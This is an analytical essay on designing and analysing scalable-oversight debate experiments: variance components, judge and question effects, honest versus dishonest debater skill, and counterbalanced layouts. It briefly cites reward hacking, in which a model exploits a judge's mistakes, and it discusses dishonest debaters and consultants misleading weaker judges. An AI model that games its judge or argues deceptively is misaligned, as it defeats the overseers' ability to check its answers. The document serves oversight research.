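# Separating debater, judge and question effects in scalable-oversight experiments

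## Debate experiments and the sources of variation in their results

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Developers train most current AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating is useful only if the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is right, and so cannot reward the system for getting it right.

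Debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues in 2018, is one possible remedy. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model decides which answer is correct. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie when both debaters are equally well informed. Experiments have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the AI judges they tested showed no comparable gain. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Adding a critic to a one-sided presentation helped the judge in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. Researchers have also begun to use debate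 in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), it reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Explaining why these results are so uneven requires a closer look at what happens in a debate experiment.

### One trial from start to finish

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate as stand-ins for future AI systems. The debates were about hard reading-comprehension questions on science-fiction short stories. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the whole story. The judge could not, and because the stories are fiction, the judge had almost no chance of knowing the answer from elsewhere.

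A trial begins by randomly assigning each debater an answer to defend. The judge reads the question and states a probability for each answer, nearly always close to 50%. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verifies as verbatim. The judge comments or asks questions, states new probabilities, and either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round. The transcript records all of this. When the judge ends the debate, the last probabilities become the verdict, which the experimenters compare with the answer key.

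The experiments need an answer key, even though oversight matters most where none exists, because without one nobody could tell whether a judge had learned something or been tricked. Experimenters therefore create the judge's ignorance artificially. Some hide the source text, as here. Others, including Carro and colleagues, hide nothing and use debaters that are more capable than the judge. This general approach is called sandwiching. The experiment measures how far help from an untrusted AI raises a non-expert's performance from its unaided level towards an expert's.

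### Consultancy, the judge alone, and how to score a verdict

A protocol is the set procedure by which AI systems inform a judge. Michael and colleagues compared debate with a protocol they called consultancy to learn whether the second debater adds anything. In consultancy, a single debater, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, the same as guessing. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a persuasive expert faces a rater who cannot check the expert's claims.

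The two protocols should also give the judge similar amounts to read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, capped every transcript at 900 words, so a consultant had 300 words per argument and each debater had 150. They ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, and averaged the results. Elasky and colleagues instead compared debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, because a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not endorse may be an unfairly weak baseline.

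In the second baseline, there is no debater, and the judge picks between the two answers after seeing only them and the question. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, treat it as a form of direct question answering. It shows how much the judge already knew. Carro and colleagues get the same information by asking each judge for an answer both before and after the debate. One of their AI judges, GPT-5.2, was right 84.9% of the time before reading the debates and 90.4% of the time after, a gain of only 5.5 percentage points.

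Three outcome measures recur:

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that pick the correct answer.
- The probability given to the correct answer separates a judge who is 55% sure from one who is 99% sure, whom accuracy treats alike.
- The Brier score is the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the correct answer. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

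The Brier score can reveal harm from misplaced confidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 over a consultancy. The latter score is worse than the 0.25 they would have received by assigning 50% probability to every claim.

### How the same protocol can score 90% or 65%

In a hypothetical experiment, a laboratory runs 100 debates on questions about short stories. One AI model plays both debaters, and a judge named Ada gets 90 questions right. A second team gives the same transcripts to another judge, Ben, who gets 65 right. A third team keeps Ada and the questions but uses a weaker model for the debaters, which often misses the decisive passage in the story, and Ada gets 65 right. A fourth team keeps Ada and the original model but picks questions that depend on what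 a character leaves unsaid, which no single quotation can settle, and Ada again gets 65 right.

All four teams followed the same rules, and none made a mistake. But a reader of the first report would conclude that debate works very well, while a reader of any of the others would conclude that it is only modestly better than guessing.

The figures are invented, but the pattern is not. Carro and colleagues used the same debater model throughout, and their AI judges moved in opposite directions: GPT-5.2 gained five and a half points from debate, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. (The fall narrowly misses the usual threshold of statistical significance, so it may be partly luck.)

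Now let Ada and Ben judge consultancies on the original questions as well.

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Ben | 65% | 75% | 70% |
| Mean | 77.5% | 72.5% | 75% |

Ada's mean is 5 points above the overall 75%, and debate's mean is 2.5 points above it. If the judge and protocol effects were additive, Ada would score 82.5% in debate. She actually scores 90%. The remaining 7.5 points are an *interaction*, an effect of the particular combination of judge and protocol. Debate is 20 points better than consultancy with Ada but 10 points worse with Ben, so its average advantage of 5 points depends heavily on who is judging.

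A *variance component* is the part of the total variance in outcomes that comes from one source, such as judges or questions. Suppose the laboratory could test every judge it might have hired, each on an endless supply of questions and debaters. Each judge would have a long-run accuracy, and the variance of those accuracies is the judge component. If the accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the component is 0.10², or 0.01. Interactions also have components, and the one for judge and protocol measures how much the benefit of debate differs from judge to judge.

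The sources of variation that an experiment can separate depend on which judges judged which questions. Two factors are *crossed* if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when Ada and Ben both judge all 100 questions. One factor is *nested* within another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. If Ada judged the first 50 questions and Ben judged the rest, questions would be nested within judges. If Ben then gave a wrong verdict on question 61, we could not tell from the data whether the question was hard for everybody or only for Ben.

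A factor is *random* if its levels represent a wider population. Ada and Ben, for example, might represent all the trained annotators the laboratory could employ. A factor is *fixed* if the claim concerns only the levels used. Protocol is normally fixed, because the experimenters want to know about debate and consultancy specifically, not about protocols in general. Judges can be either, depending on whether the experimenters want to draw conclusions about a wider population of judges or only the ones they used.

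A *replicate* is a repeat of the same combination of protocol, debaters, judge and question. If the verdict changes on the second attempt, none of those factors can explain the change, so replicates measure the remaining noise directly. Without replicates, the noise can't be separated from the interaction among all the factors. Anand (2026) makes this point in *Ask Which, Not How Good* about AI judges that score other AI systems. Replicates are easy to collect from an AI judge, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last. A human judge remembers the story, so Michael and colleagues let nobody judge two questions about the same story.

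### Where the methods come from

Educational testing faced this problem decades ago, because an essay's mark depends on the pupil, the prompt and the marker. Older test theory put everything except the pupil's true ability into a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that term into its sources. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972) was the theory's first comprehensive treatment. Brennan's 1992 teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, is a short introduction, and Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard source for the algebra. Psychologists met the same problem in language experiments, where Coleman (1964) and Clark (1973) argued that the words are a sample just as the participants are, and that a finding should hold for other words too. The statistical methods of the time handled this clumsily, but *Mixed-effects modeling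 with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) showed how newer software could treat participants and words as crossed random factors in a single model. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) catalogued the possible designs. In a debate experiment, the judges correspond to the markers or participants, and the questions to the prompts or words.

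### Why 500 verdicts from 5 judges are not 500 observations

Suppose five judges each deliver 100 verdicts, all on different questions, and 78% of the 500 are correct. The textbook standard error of a proportion is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. That formula assumes the verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same judge are not. If a judge gets 50 of her first 55 verdicts right, that record makes it more likely that her 56th is right, because her skill affects all of them.

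The judge component makes the cost visible. Take the value of 0.01 from above. The total variance of a single verdict is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172, which leaves 0.162 for everything else. Five judges contribute five independent draws of judging skill, however many verdicts each of them gives, so the variance of the overall accuracy is

0.01 / 5 + 0.162 / 500 ≈ 0.0023.

The standard error is the square root of this, 4.8 points, which is two and a half times what the textbook formula for independent verdicts gives. The 500 verdicts therefore provide about as much precision as 74 independent ones. Collecting 50,000 verdicts from the same five judges would reduce the error only to 4.5 points, because the first term would not change. Spreading the original 500 verdicts across fifty judges, with ten each, would reduce it to 2.3 points. If the five judges had all judged the same 100 questions,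 the calculation would need another term, because verdicts on the same question would also be correlated through its difficulty.

Having every judge work under both protocols solves part of the problem. Ada's general advantage of 5 points then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The 7.5 points specific to the combination of Ada and debate do not cancel, and extra questions cannot average them out. Anand derives the same result for benchmarks scored by an AI judge, where the error from the interaction between the system under test and the judge is divided only by the number of judges. In an essay-marking example from Brennan's module, pupils' scores based on three prompts and two markers have a reliability of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The classical formula, which treats all error alike, predicts 0.85 if the number of prompts doubles. The correct figure is 0.82, because adding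 prompts does not reduce the markers' disagreement about particular pupils.

Judd and colleagues report that analyses which leave out one of two random factors find far too many differences significant, and they suspect that this is why many psychology findings failed to replicate. The same error can occur in debate experiments. Michael and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their tests treat all debates as independent, although several questions came from the same story, some questions had more than one debate, and the mix of participants differed between protocols. They ran additional checks of their conclusions. Carro and colleagues avoided the repeated use of judges by giving each human participant a single debate, but their claims all come from ten scientific and technological topics, so some verdicts still share a topic.

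## Deciding what the result should apply to, and writing the model

Suppose debate beats consultancy by 5 percentage points in an experiment with two judges (Ada and Ben), 100 questions and one debater model. This could mean that these two judges did better with debate on these questions with this debater. It could also mean that they would do better on other questions of the same kind, or that other judges would too. The estimate is 5 points in every case, but the margin of error is larger for broader claims because they are subject to more sources of chance variation. Experimenters should therefore write down which claim they are making before they write an equation.

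A usable claim specifies the questions, judges and debaters it covers, either by naming the levels used or by naming the population they represent. An example is "When GPT-5.2 plays both debaters, this company's trained annotators reach more correct verdicts in debate than in consultancy on hard reading-comprehension questions." In this example, the debater is a fixed effect, and the annotators and questions are random effects.

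### These questions, or others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

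The standard error can be much larger for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Suppose an AI judge gives ten verdicts on each of 100 questions and is right 80% of the time. The variance of a single verdict is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose 0.10 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.06 from the judge's inconsistency on the same question. For benchmark accuracy, only the inconsistency counts, because a repeat of the experiment would use the same questions. The standard error is √(0.06 / 1,000), or 0.8 percentage points. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions also counts, so the standard error is √(0.10 / 100 + 0.06 / 1,000), or 3.3 points.

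NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, compares the two measures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

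Debate experiments nearly always need generalized accuracy. The experimenters already have the answers to their own questions, so a result that held only for those questions would be of little use.

In language research, Clark (1973) called the failure to treat words as a sample the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The same mistake is easy to make with debates. Suppose 20 judges all judge the same ten questions in debate and another ten in consultancy. If the difficulty of questions has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difficulty of the two sets will typically differ by about 9 points by chance (20 × √(2/10)). Because all 20 judges face that difference, it will look like an effect of the protocol in a test that compares each judge's two averages, and adding more judges will make the false result look more certain.

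Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which means at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%. Clark's remedy, a corrected test statistic, was instead very conservative when the items varied little. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, proposed mixed models, which contain both fixed and random factors. Wolsiefer notes, in a discussion of implicit measures, that without such models a result extends to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

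The blog Data Colada criticises this literature for asking for large numbers of stimuli while paying little attention to how researchers choose them, and for assuming that any set is a representative sample. It recommends choosing stimuli so that any effect they produce occurs for the hypothesised reason. The criticism is relevant to debate experiments, where nobody draws questions at random. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous, and paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. They favoured this dataset partly because debaters can find quotations for either side in a long story. On many other datasets, the debater with the wrong answer often conceded. Their results therefore generalise to questions that would pass the same filter, but not to hard questions in general, even if the analysis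 treats questions as random.

### The full model for one verdict

Score a verdict as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The full model is then

verdict = μ + P + Q + J + D + PQ + PJ + PD + QJ + QD + JD + C + E.

A single letter stands for the effect of the particular protocol, question, judge or debaters in that trial. A pair of letters stands for an interaction, not a product. The equation extends the one Judd and colleagues give for participants, targets and conditions. It substitutes judges for participants, questions for targets, and protocols for conditions, and it adds debaters.

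| Term | Source | What it would look like in the data |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall mean | 75% of all verdicts are correct |
| P | Protocol | Debates lead to more correct verdicts than consultancies |
| Q | Question | Nearly every judge gets question 61 wrong under both protocols |
| J | Judge | Ada is right more often than Ben overall |
| D | Debaters | Judges do better whenever one particular AI model supplies the arguments |
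| PQ | Protocol and question | Debate helps when a quotation can settle the question, but not otherwise |
| PJ | Protocol and judge | Ada does better in debate and Ben in consultancy |
| PD | Protocol and debaters | One model's arguments help judges in debate but mislead them in consultancy |
| QJ | Question and judge | Ben, who used to sail, gets the questions about ships right under both protocols |
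| QD | Question and debaters | One model misses the decisive passage in long stories but not in short ones |
| JD | Judge and debaters | One model's confident tone persuades Ben but not Ada |
| C | Combinations of three or more | The confident tone misleads Ben only in consultancy |
| E | Replicate noise | Ada repeats the same combination and changes her verdict |

Experimenters estimate each effect of a fixed factor directly, but estimate a variance component for a random factor. An interaction is random if either of its factors is random. With two protocols and a sample of judges, they therefore estimate the protocol effect P itself, and a variance component for both the judge effect J and the protocol-judge interaction PJ.

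These components depend on how the analyst codes the protocol. Judd and colleagues code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so P is half the difference between protocols, and J measures differences between judges' averages over both protocols. Ada's accuracy in debate is then 75 + 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 = 90%, where 2.5, 5 and 7.5 are P, J and PJ. Many analysts instead code consultancy as 0 and debate as 1. J then measures differences between judges in consultancy alone, where Ben (75%) is more accurate than Ada (70%). Both codings describe the same data, but interpreting a judge component in software output requires knowing which one the analyst used.

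Judd and colleagues also allow a judge's overall performance to correlate with the size of the protocol effect. A negative correlation would mean that weaker judges gain more from debate, and a positive one that debate mostly helps judges who were already good. The sign matters because scalable oversight is meant to help the weaker judge.

Replicate noise in a debate experiment has two parts. Debaters who start again write a different transcript, and a judge who rereads the same transcript may give a different verdict. When several judges evaluate each transcript, the analyst can separate the two parts by adding a term for the transcript, nested within its combination of protocol, question and debaters. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses this structure for AI judges that score other AI systems. It separates variation between scenarios, variation between responses to the same scenario, and differences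 between judges.

Average accuracy doesn't show how large these components are. In NIST's tests, AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on checking whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their performance varied less between attempts but more between questions.

The terms in the equation can add up to more than 100%. If question 61 were 20 points easier than average, Ada's expected accuracy in debate would be 110%. Analysts often avoid this by modelling the log-odds of a correct verdict, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. The terms on the right stay the same except for E, which disappears because p already allows for the chance that the verdict goes the other way. Changing the scale can create or remove interactions. Suppose debate adds 0.5 to the log-odds of two judges. One who starts at 50% rises to 62%, and one who starts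 at 90% rises to 94%. Debate helps the first judge three times as much in percentage points, an interaction that doesn't appear in log-odds.

### Honest skill minus dishonest skill

The debater term D needs more care than the others because a debate has two debaters with opposite effects on accuracy. The honest debater argues for the correct answer and the dishonest debater for the wrong one, whatever either of them believes. A more skilful honest debater makes a correct verdict more likely, and a more skilful dishonest debater makes it less likely. On the log-odds scale, when model *a* is honest and model *b* is dishonest,

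D = H(a) − F(b) + M(a, b).

H is a model's skill at arguing for the correct answer, F is its skill at arguing for the false one, and M is any effect specific to the pairing.

Khan and colleagues used the same formula without M, and measured skill in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose model A has an honest rating of 200 and a dishonest rating of 100, while model B has 400 and 300. The judge then reaches the correct verdict this often:

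| Honest debater | A is dishonest | B is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 36% |
| B | 85% | 64% |

When either model debates itself, the judge is right 64% of the time. An experimenter who ran only those debates would conclude that A and B were equally good debaters, although B is far stronger in both roles. Self-play measures only the gap between a model's honest and dishonest skill, which is 100 points for both models. Comparing the two models requires debates between them. When A is the dishonest debater, replacing A with B on the honest side raises accuracy from 64% to 85%, so B's honest skill must be 200 points higher than A's. The same comparison on the dishonest side gives the difference in dishonest skill. Because the percentages depend only on differences between ratings, adding 50 points to every rating would change none of them. Khan and colleagues therefore set one model's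 rating to zero.

The distinction affects how to interpret high judge accuracy. Michael and colleagues warn that their judges' high accuracy may partly reflect mistakes by dishonest debaters, who might have missed winning strategies or given up too easily. They could not check this from the transcripts, because that would require inventing better lies and guessing whether the judge would believe them. In the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Gemini Pro 1.5 played both sides, so high accuracy could come from either a strong honest side or a weak dishonest one.

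Khan and colleagues ran mixed pairs in a tournament of 20 debaters built from four AI models. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models, so honest skill had grown faster than dishonest skill. In separate self-play debates on new questions, the more persuasive models also led to higher judge accuracy, as the formula predicts. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a different pattern on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Debaters' success stayed constant as their general capability rose, which the paper attributes to the adversarial nature of debate. Success would stay constant if both skills improved equally or if neither improved, and mixed pairs are needed to distinguish the two cases.

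The formula is a variant of the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from wins and losses. The standard version gives each player a single skill, and the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two players' skills. This version cannot describe self-play, because a model debating itself would win half the time on each side and the judge would always be right 50% of the time. Giving each model two skills removes this restriction but requires an answer key to show which side was honest. Khan and colleagues also calculated single ratings, which need no key, by having each pair of models swap answers and averaging the results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instead divides the ratings by whether a model argues for or against the position it took before the debate. That division is useful where there is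 no agreed answer, or where the debater may be mistaken about it.

Psychology's social relations model, designed for data in which people rate or respond to one another, has a similar structure. Its effects for the actor, the partner and their particular relationship correspond to H, F and M. It also allows a person's effects as actor and as partner to be correlated. This matters for debate because a model that argues well for one side probably argues well for the other. Suppose both skills have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points across AI models and a correlation of 0.9. In self-play, most of the variation cancels and D has a standard deviation of only 45 points, compared with 141 in debates between unrelated models. A small debater component in a self-play experiment is therefore no evidence that debaters are interchangeable.

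In consultancy, there is no opponent to offset the consultant's effect. An honest consultant contributes H, a dishonest one contributes −F, and the experiment averages the two. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for more persuasive arguments raised judges' accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy, because consultants improved most when arguing for the wrong answer. An equation with a D term but no PD term would average these opposite effects and could suggest that the debaters' skill hardly matters.

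### A chosen panel or a sample of judges

Researchers disagree most about whether the result should apply beyond the judges tested. Suppose Ada and Ben have each judged so many questions that luck in the questions no longer matters. Debate raised Ada's score by 20 points and lowered Ben's by 10. If the claim concerns only these two judges, the average gain is 5 points with almost no error. If they represent a population of judges, the experiment contains only two observations, 20 and −10, and the standard error is 15 points. Two observations give such a poor estimate of the spread that a 95% interval extends about 190 points in each direction, so the experiment provides essentially no evidence about other judges.

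Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues for treating AI judges as fixed. The paper studies AI judges that label texts or score the outputs of other AI systems. Messing models the test items and the wording of the judge's prompt as random, but not the judges, because researchers "select judge models with intent" and seldom want to generalise to a population of models.

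A fixed judge can still distort a result. In a safety benchmark where three AI judges rated 141 responses, differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and another on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53–70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, so a researcher would have to multiply them by 2.1 to 3.3 to match the corrected values.

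More data can make this worse. Messing took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers, and had three AI judges score each match using five versions of the prompt. The target was the average over all 15 combinations. Naive 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained this average about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The share being estimated was near 39%, so the interval extends about 10 points either way with 100 matches and 2 points with 2,000. If the result for the chosen judge and prompt differs from the average by 3 points, the interval will usually contain the average with 100 matches but miss it with 2,000.

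Both findings depend on what the claim covers. The naive interval failed because it used one judge to estimate a panel's average. It would have been adequate for a claim about that judge with that prompt. Messing acknowledges that the corrected intervals are too wide for a fixed panel. They include variance for generalising to new judges, even though the equation treats the judges as fixed. In simulations where the target was a fixed panel, they contained the true value 99–100% of the time instead of 95%. In the safety example, leaving out the differences between the judges' averages would reduce the corrected standard error by about a quarter, since √(1 − 0.438) is 0.75. So some of the reported shortfall comes from generalising to other judges, and some would remain even for a claim about these three.

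Anand treats the judges as a sample from a judge population, and argues that a reliability figure is undetermined until the researcher names that population. On one benchmark, removing three of the nine judges raised the highest reliability that a single judge could reach from 0.60 to 0.80. However, AI judges are rarely a proper sample of any population. Anand concedes that the six judges in the main analysis are not independent draws, because they come from two companies, at three levels of capability. Judges from the same company may make similar mistakes, in which case the six provide less information than six independent judges would.

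Treating the judge as fixed is right for a team that has already chosen its judge, for instance to reward debaters during training. The team needs to know whether debate works with that judge, not how well it works on average with others, so it can spend its whole budget on questions and debaters. But the result no longer applies if the provider replaces the judge, and nobody with a different judge can rely on it. In the benchmark *GIM* (2026), for example, the five AI judges differed in leniency by up to 1.10 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a 50% chance of a pass to 75%. Once the developers had estimated each judge's leniency and subtracted it, any of the five could replace the others, but this correction does not work for a new judge whose leniency nobody has measured.

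Treating judges as a random effect is right when the conclusion is that debate helps weaker judges, which is what most scalable-oversight researchers want to show. It requires many judges and a population that the researcher can describe. These requirements are easiest to meet with human judges. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 annotators and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. The natural population is annotators who would pass the same selection.

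Researchers using three to six AI judges often want the general conclusion but have too few judges to support it. They should report the difference between protocols for each judge separately and say that the average applies only to this panel. They can also repeat the analysis leaving out one judge at a time, as Messing did. In the safety example, the terms involving judges made up 73% of the variance with the full panel and between 68% and 83% with any one judge removed, so the result did not depend on a single unusual judge.

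The same choice applies to debaters. Two named AI models are normally fixed effects, while the members of a university debate team can represent other skilled debaters.

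## Assigning debaters, judges and questions

About a dozen factors affect a verdict, and no analysis can separate the effects of two that always change together. If Ada judges only debates and Ben judges only consultancies, a 10-point advantage for debate could arise because debate is the better protocol or because Ada is the better judge. Collecting more verdicts with the same assignments won't show which explanation is right. Experimenters therefore need to decide who judges what before they collect any data.

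### What each layout can and cannot separate

Judd and colleagues worked out which variance components an experiment can estimate under each way of crossing or nesting participants, targets and conditions. The table applies their results to judges, questions and protocols, and extends them to debaters and transcripts. The letters match those in the full model, except that the table splits replicate noise into T, the noise from new transcripts, and E, the noise from new verdicts on the same transcript. Except where noted, one AI model supplies all the arguments.

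| Layout | Components it can estimate | Components it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed, with repeated transcripts and repeated verdicts | J, Q, PJ, PQ, QJ, C, T, E | None |
| Fully crossed, but one transcript per question in each protocol and one verdict per judge | J, Q, PJ, QJ | PQ with T; C with E |
| Fully crossed, but one verdict per transcript | J, Q, PJ, PQ, QJ | T with C and E |
| Split question sets (every judge uses both protocols, on different questions) | J, Q, PJ, PQ | QJ with C and E |
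| Judges nested in protocols | Q, PQ | J with PJ; QJ with C and E |
| One judge per debater | Q, PQ | J with D and JD; PJ with PD |
| One judge for the whole experiment, several debaters | Q, D, PQ, PD, QD, for that judge only | J with the overall mean; PJ with P |

With split question sets or nested judges, PQ also includes T unless each question has at least two transcripts in each protocol.

Nesting judges in protocols, so that each judge uses only one, prevents one debate from influencing the verdict on another. Carro and colleagues did this with their human participants. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, but differences between judges no longer cancel out. If judges' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points and each protocol gets ten judges, the two groups' average accuracies will typically differ by about 4.5 points by chance (10 × √(2/10)). This design also can't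 be used to estimate PJ, which is whether debate helps some judges and harms others, because no judge has tried both protocols.

Elasky and colleagues used one judge per debater in their five pairings. On the same set of programming problems, debate improved the judge's score by 14 points over consultancy when Qwen3.5-122B debated and Qwen3.5-35B judged. When Qwen3.5-35B debated and the much smaller Qwen3-4B judged, the difference was −0.2 points. Each figure is a fair comparison of protocols, because the debater and judge stay the same within a pairing. The difference between the two figures is harder to explain, because both the debater and the judge changed. Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. They acknowledge that five pairings cannot separate this explanation from broader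 differences in capability.

Having Qwen3-4B judge the debates of Qwen3.5-122B would help separate debater and judge effects. If Qwen3-4B still gained nothing, the small judge would be the likely obstacle. If it gained as much as the larger judge, the likely obstacle would be the original debater.

Using a single judge reduces the number of runs further. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) tested three AI models, each with and without a calculator, on 100 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. This is a sound way to compare debaters, but if debate beats consultancy, we can't tell from the data whether it would do so with any other judge.

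### Live judging and fixed transcripts

In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge shapes the transcript by asking questions and choosing when to stop, and the debaters can see the judge's current probabilities. Two judges of the same question therefore never read the same text, and the judge component includes skill at questioning and stopping as well as reading. Stopping matters a good deal. In 33% of the mistaken verdicts on human debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides.

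A fixed transcript records a debate that ended before judging began, so any number of judges can read the same text, and any disagreement must come from differences among the judges. But they also share the transcript's flaws. If the honest debater overlooked the decisive quotation, all 20 judges of that transcript may reach the wrong verdict, and their verdicts provide little evidence about how a second debate on the question would turn out.

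Consultancy transcripts are harder to fix in advance because the judge's questions are part of the protocol. Khan and colleagues solved this by having GPT-4-Turbo question the consultant, then giving the finished transcript to a human judge. They also ran live versions, in which the human judge also asked the questions. Human judges were equally accurate in live and fixed debates. Elasky and colleagues left out judges' questions after a preliminary trial found no significant effect on accuracy.

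Live judging and judging from transcripts can have the same average results but different variance components, because judging live may help judges who ask good questions and hurt those who ask poor ones. Experimenters can check this by giving each live transcript to a second judge. If Ben does much better with Ada's transcripts than with his own, part of Ada's advantage comes from the questions she asks.

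### Why human judges need split question sets

A person who has read a debate on a question cannot judge a consultancy on the same question afresh, because they have already seen the case for both answers and the best quotations. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, participants also learned the correct answer at the end of each trial. Khan and colleagues used each story only once with human judges, which left them 200 questions, compared with 691 for AI judges.

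The usual remedy is a counterbalanced design. *planning for precision* (2017) describes the general scheme, which randomly divides the participants into as many groups as there are conditions and the items into the same number of lists. With three protocols, this gives a Latin square, in which each protocol occurs once in every row and once in every column.

| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
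| Group 1 | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
| Group 2 | Consultancy | Judge alone | Debate |
| Group 3 | Judge alone | Debate | Consultancy |

Every judge uses every protocol and every question appears under every protocol, so differences in judges' general skill and in question difficulty cancel. However, the design cannot isolate QJ. If Ben, the former sailor, judges a question about ships only in debate, his success could come from his knowledge of ships, from something about debate that suits him on that question, or from luck.

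Long experiments can exhaust human judges. Judd and colleagues describe designs that reduce each person's workload by repeating a small crossed experiment with new people and new items. In their example, 32 participants and 32 targets form eight groups, each with four participants and four targets. Each participant responds only to the four targets in their group, while the experiment samples 32 targets.

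### Balancing order, sides and time

Some AI judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Khan and colleagues therefore showed AI judges every debate twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time. Carro and colleagues did the same, which turned 100 debates into 200. The two versions contain the same arguments, so they don't count as two independent debates. Human judges would recognise the second version, so experimenters can only randomise the order for them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also randomises the order when two consultants advise the judge independently.

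If both debaters write each round simultaneously, neither can reply to the other within the round, so swapping their texts is enough to balance speaking order. If they take turns, the second speaker can rebut the first, and a swapped transcript would show the rebuttal before the argument. Balancing then requires a new debate with the order reversed. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous rounds because earlier work had found that taking turns can favour the second speaker. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer to write. To keep the delay from revealing the answer, they showed the judge neither speech until both were ready.

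Experimenters also need to balance which side is correct. In debates between different models, each model should argue for the correct answer equally often, because otherwise its skill at arguing honestly will be hard to separate from its skill at arguing dishonestly. In consultancy, assigning exactly half the consultants to the correct answer is better than tossing a coin for each one. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones, for an average of 75%. If a coin decides the side in 24 consultancies, the split will be at least as uneven as 15 to 9 about three times in ten. With 15 honest consultants, the expected accuracy rises to 79%, enough to hide a 4-point advantage for debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* avoids this by running each question once for each side.

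The same care applies to questions that ask whether a claim is true. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* balanced true and false claims about COVID-19 across its human judges. It also used a set of climate claims with AI judges only. That set had 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge that called every claim true would have been right about 80% of the time.

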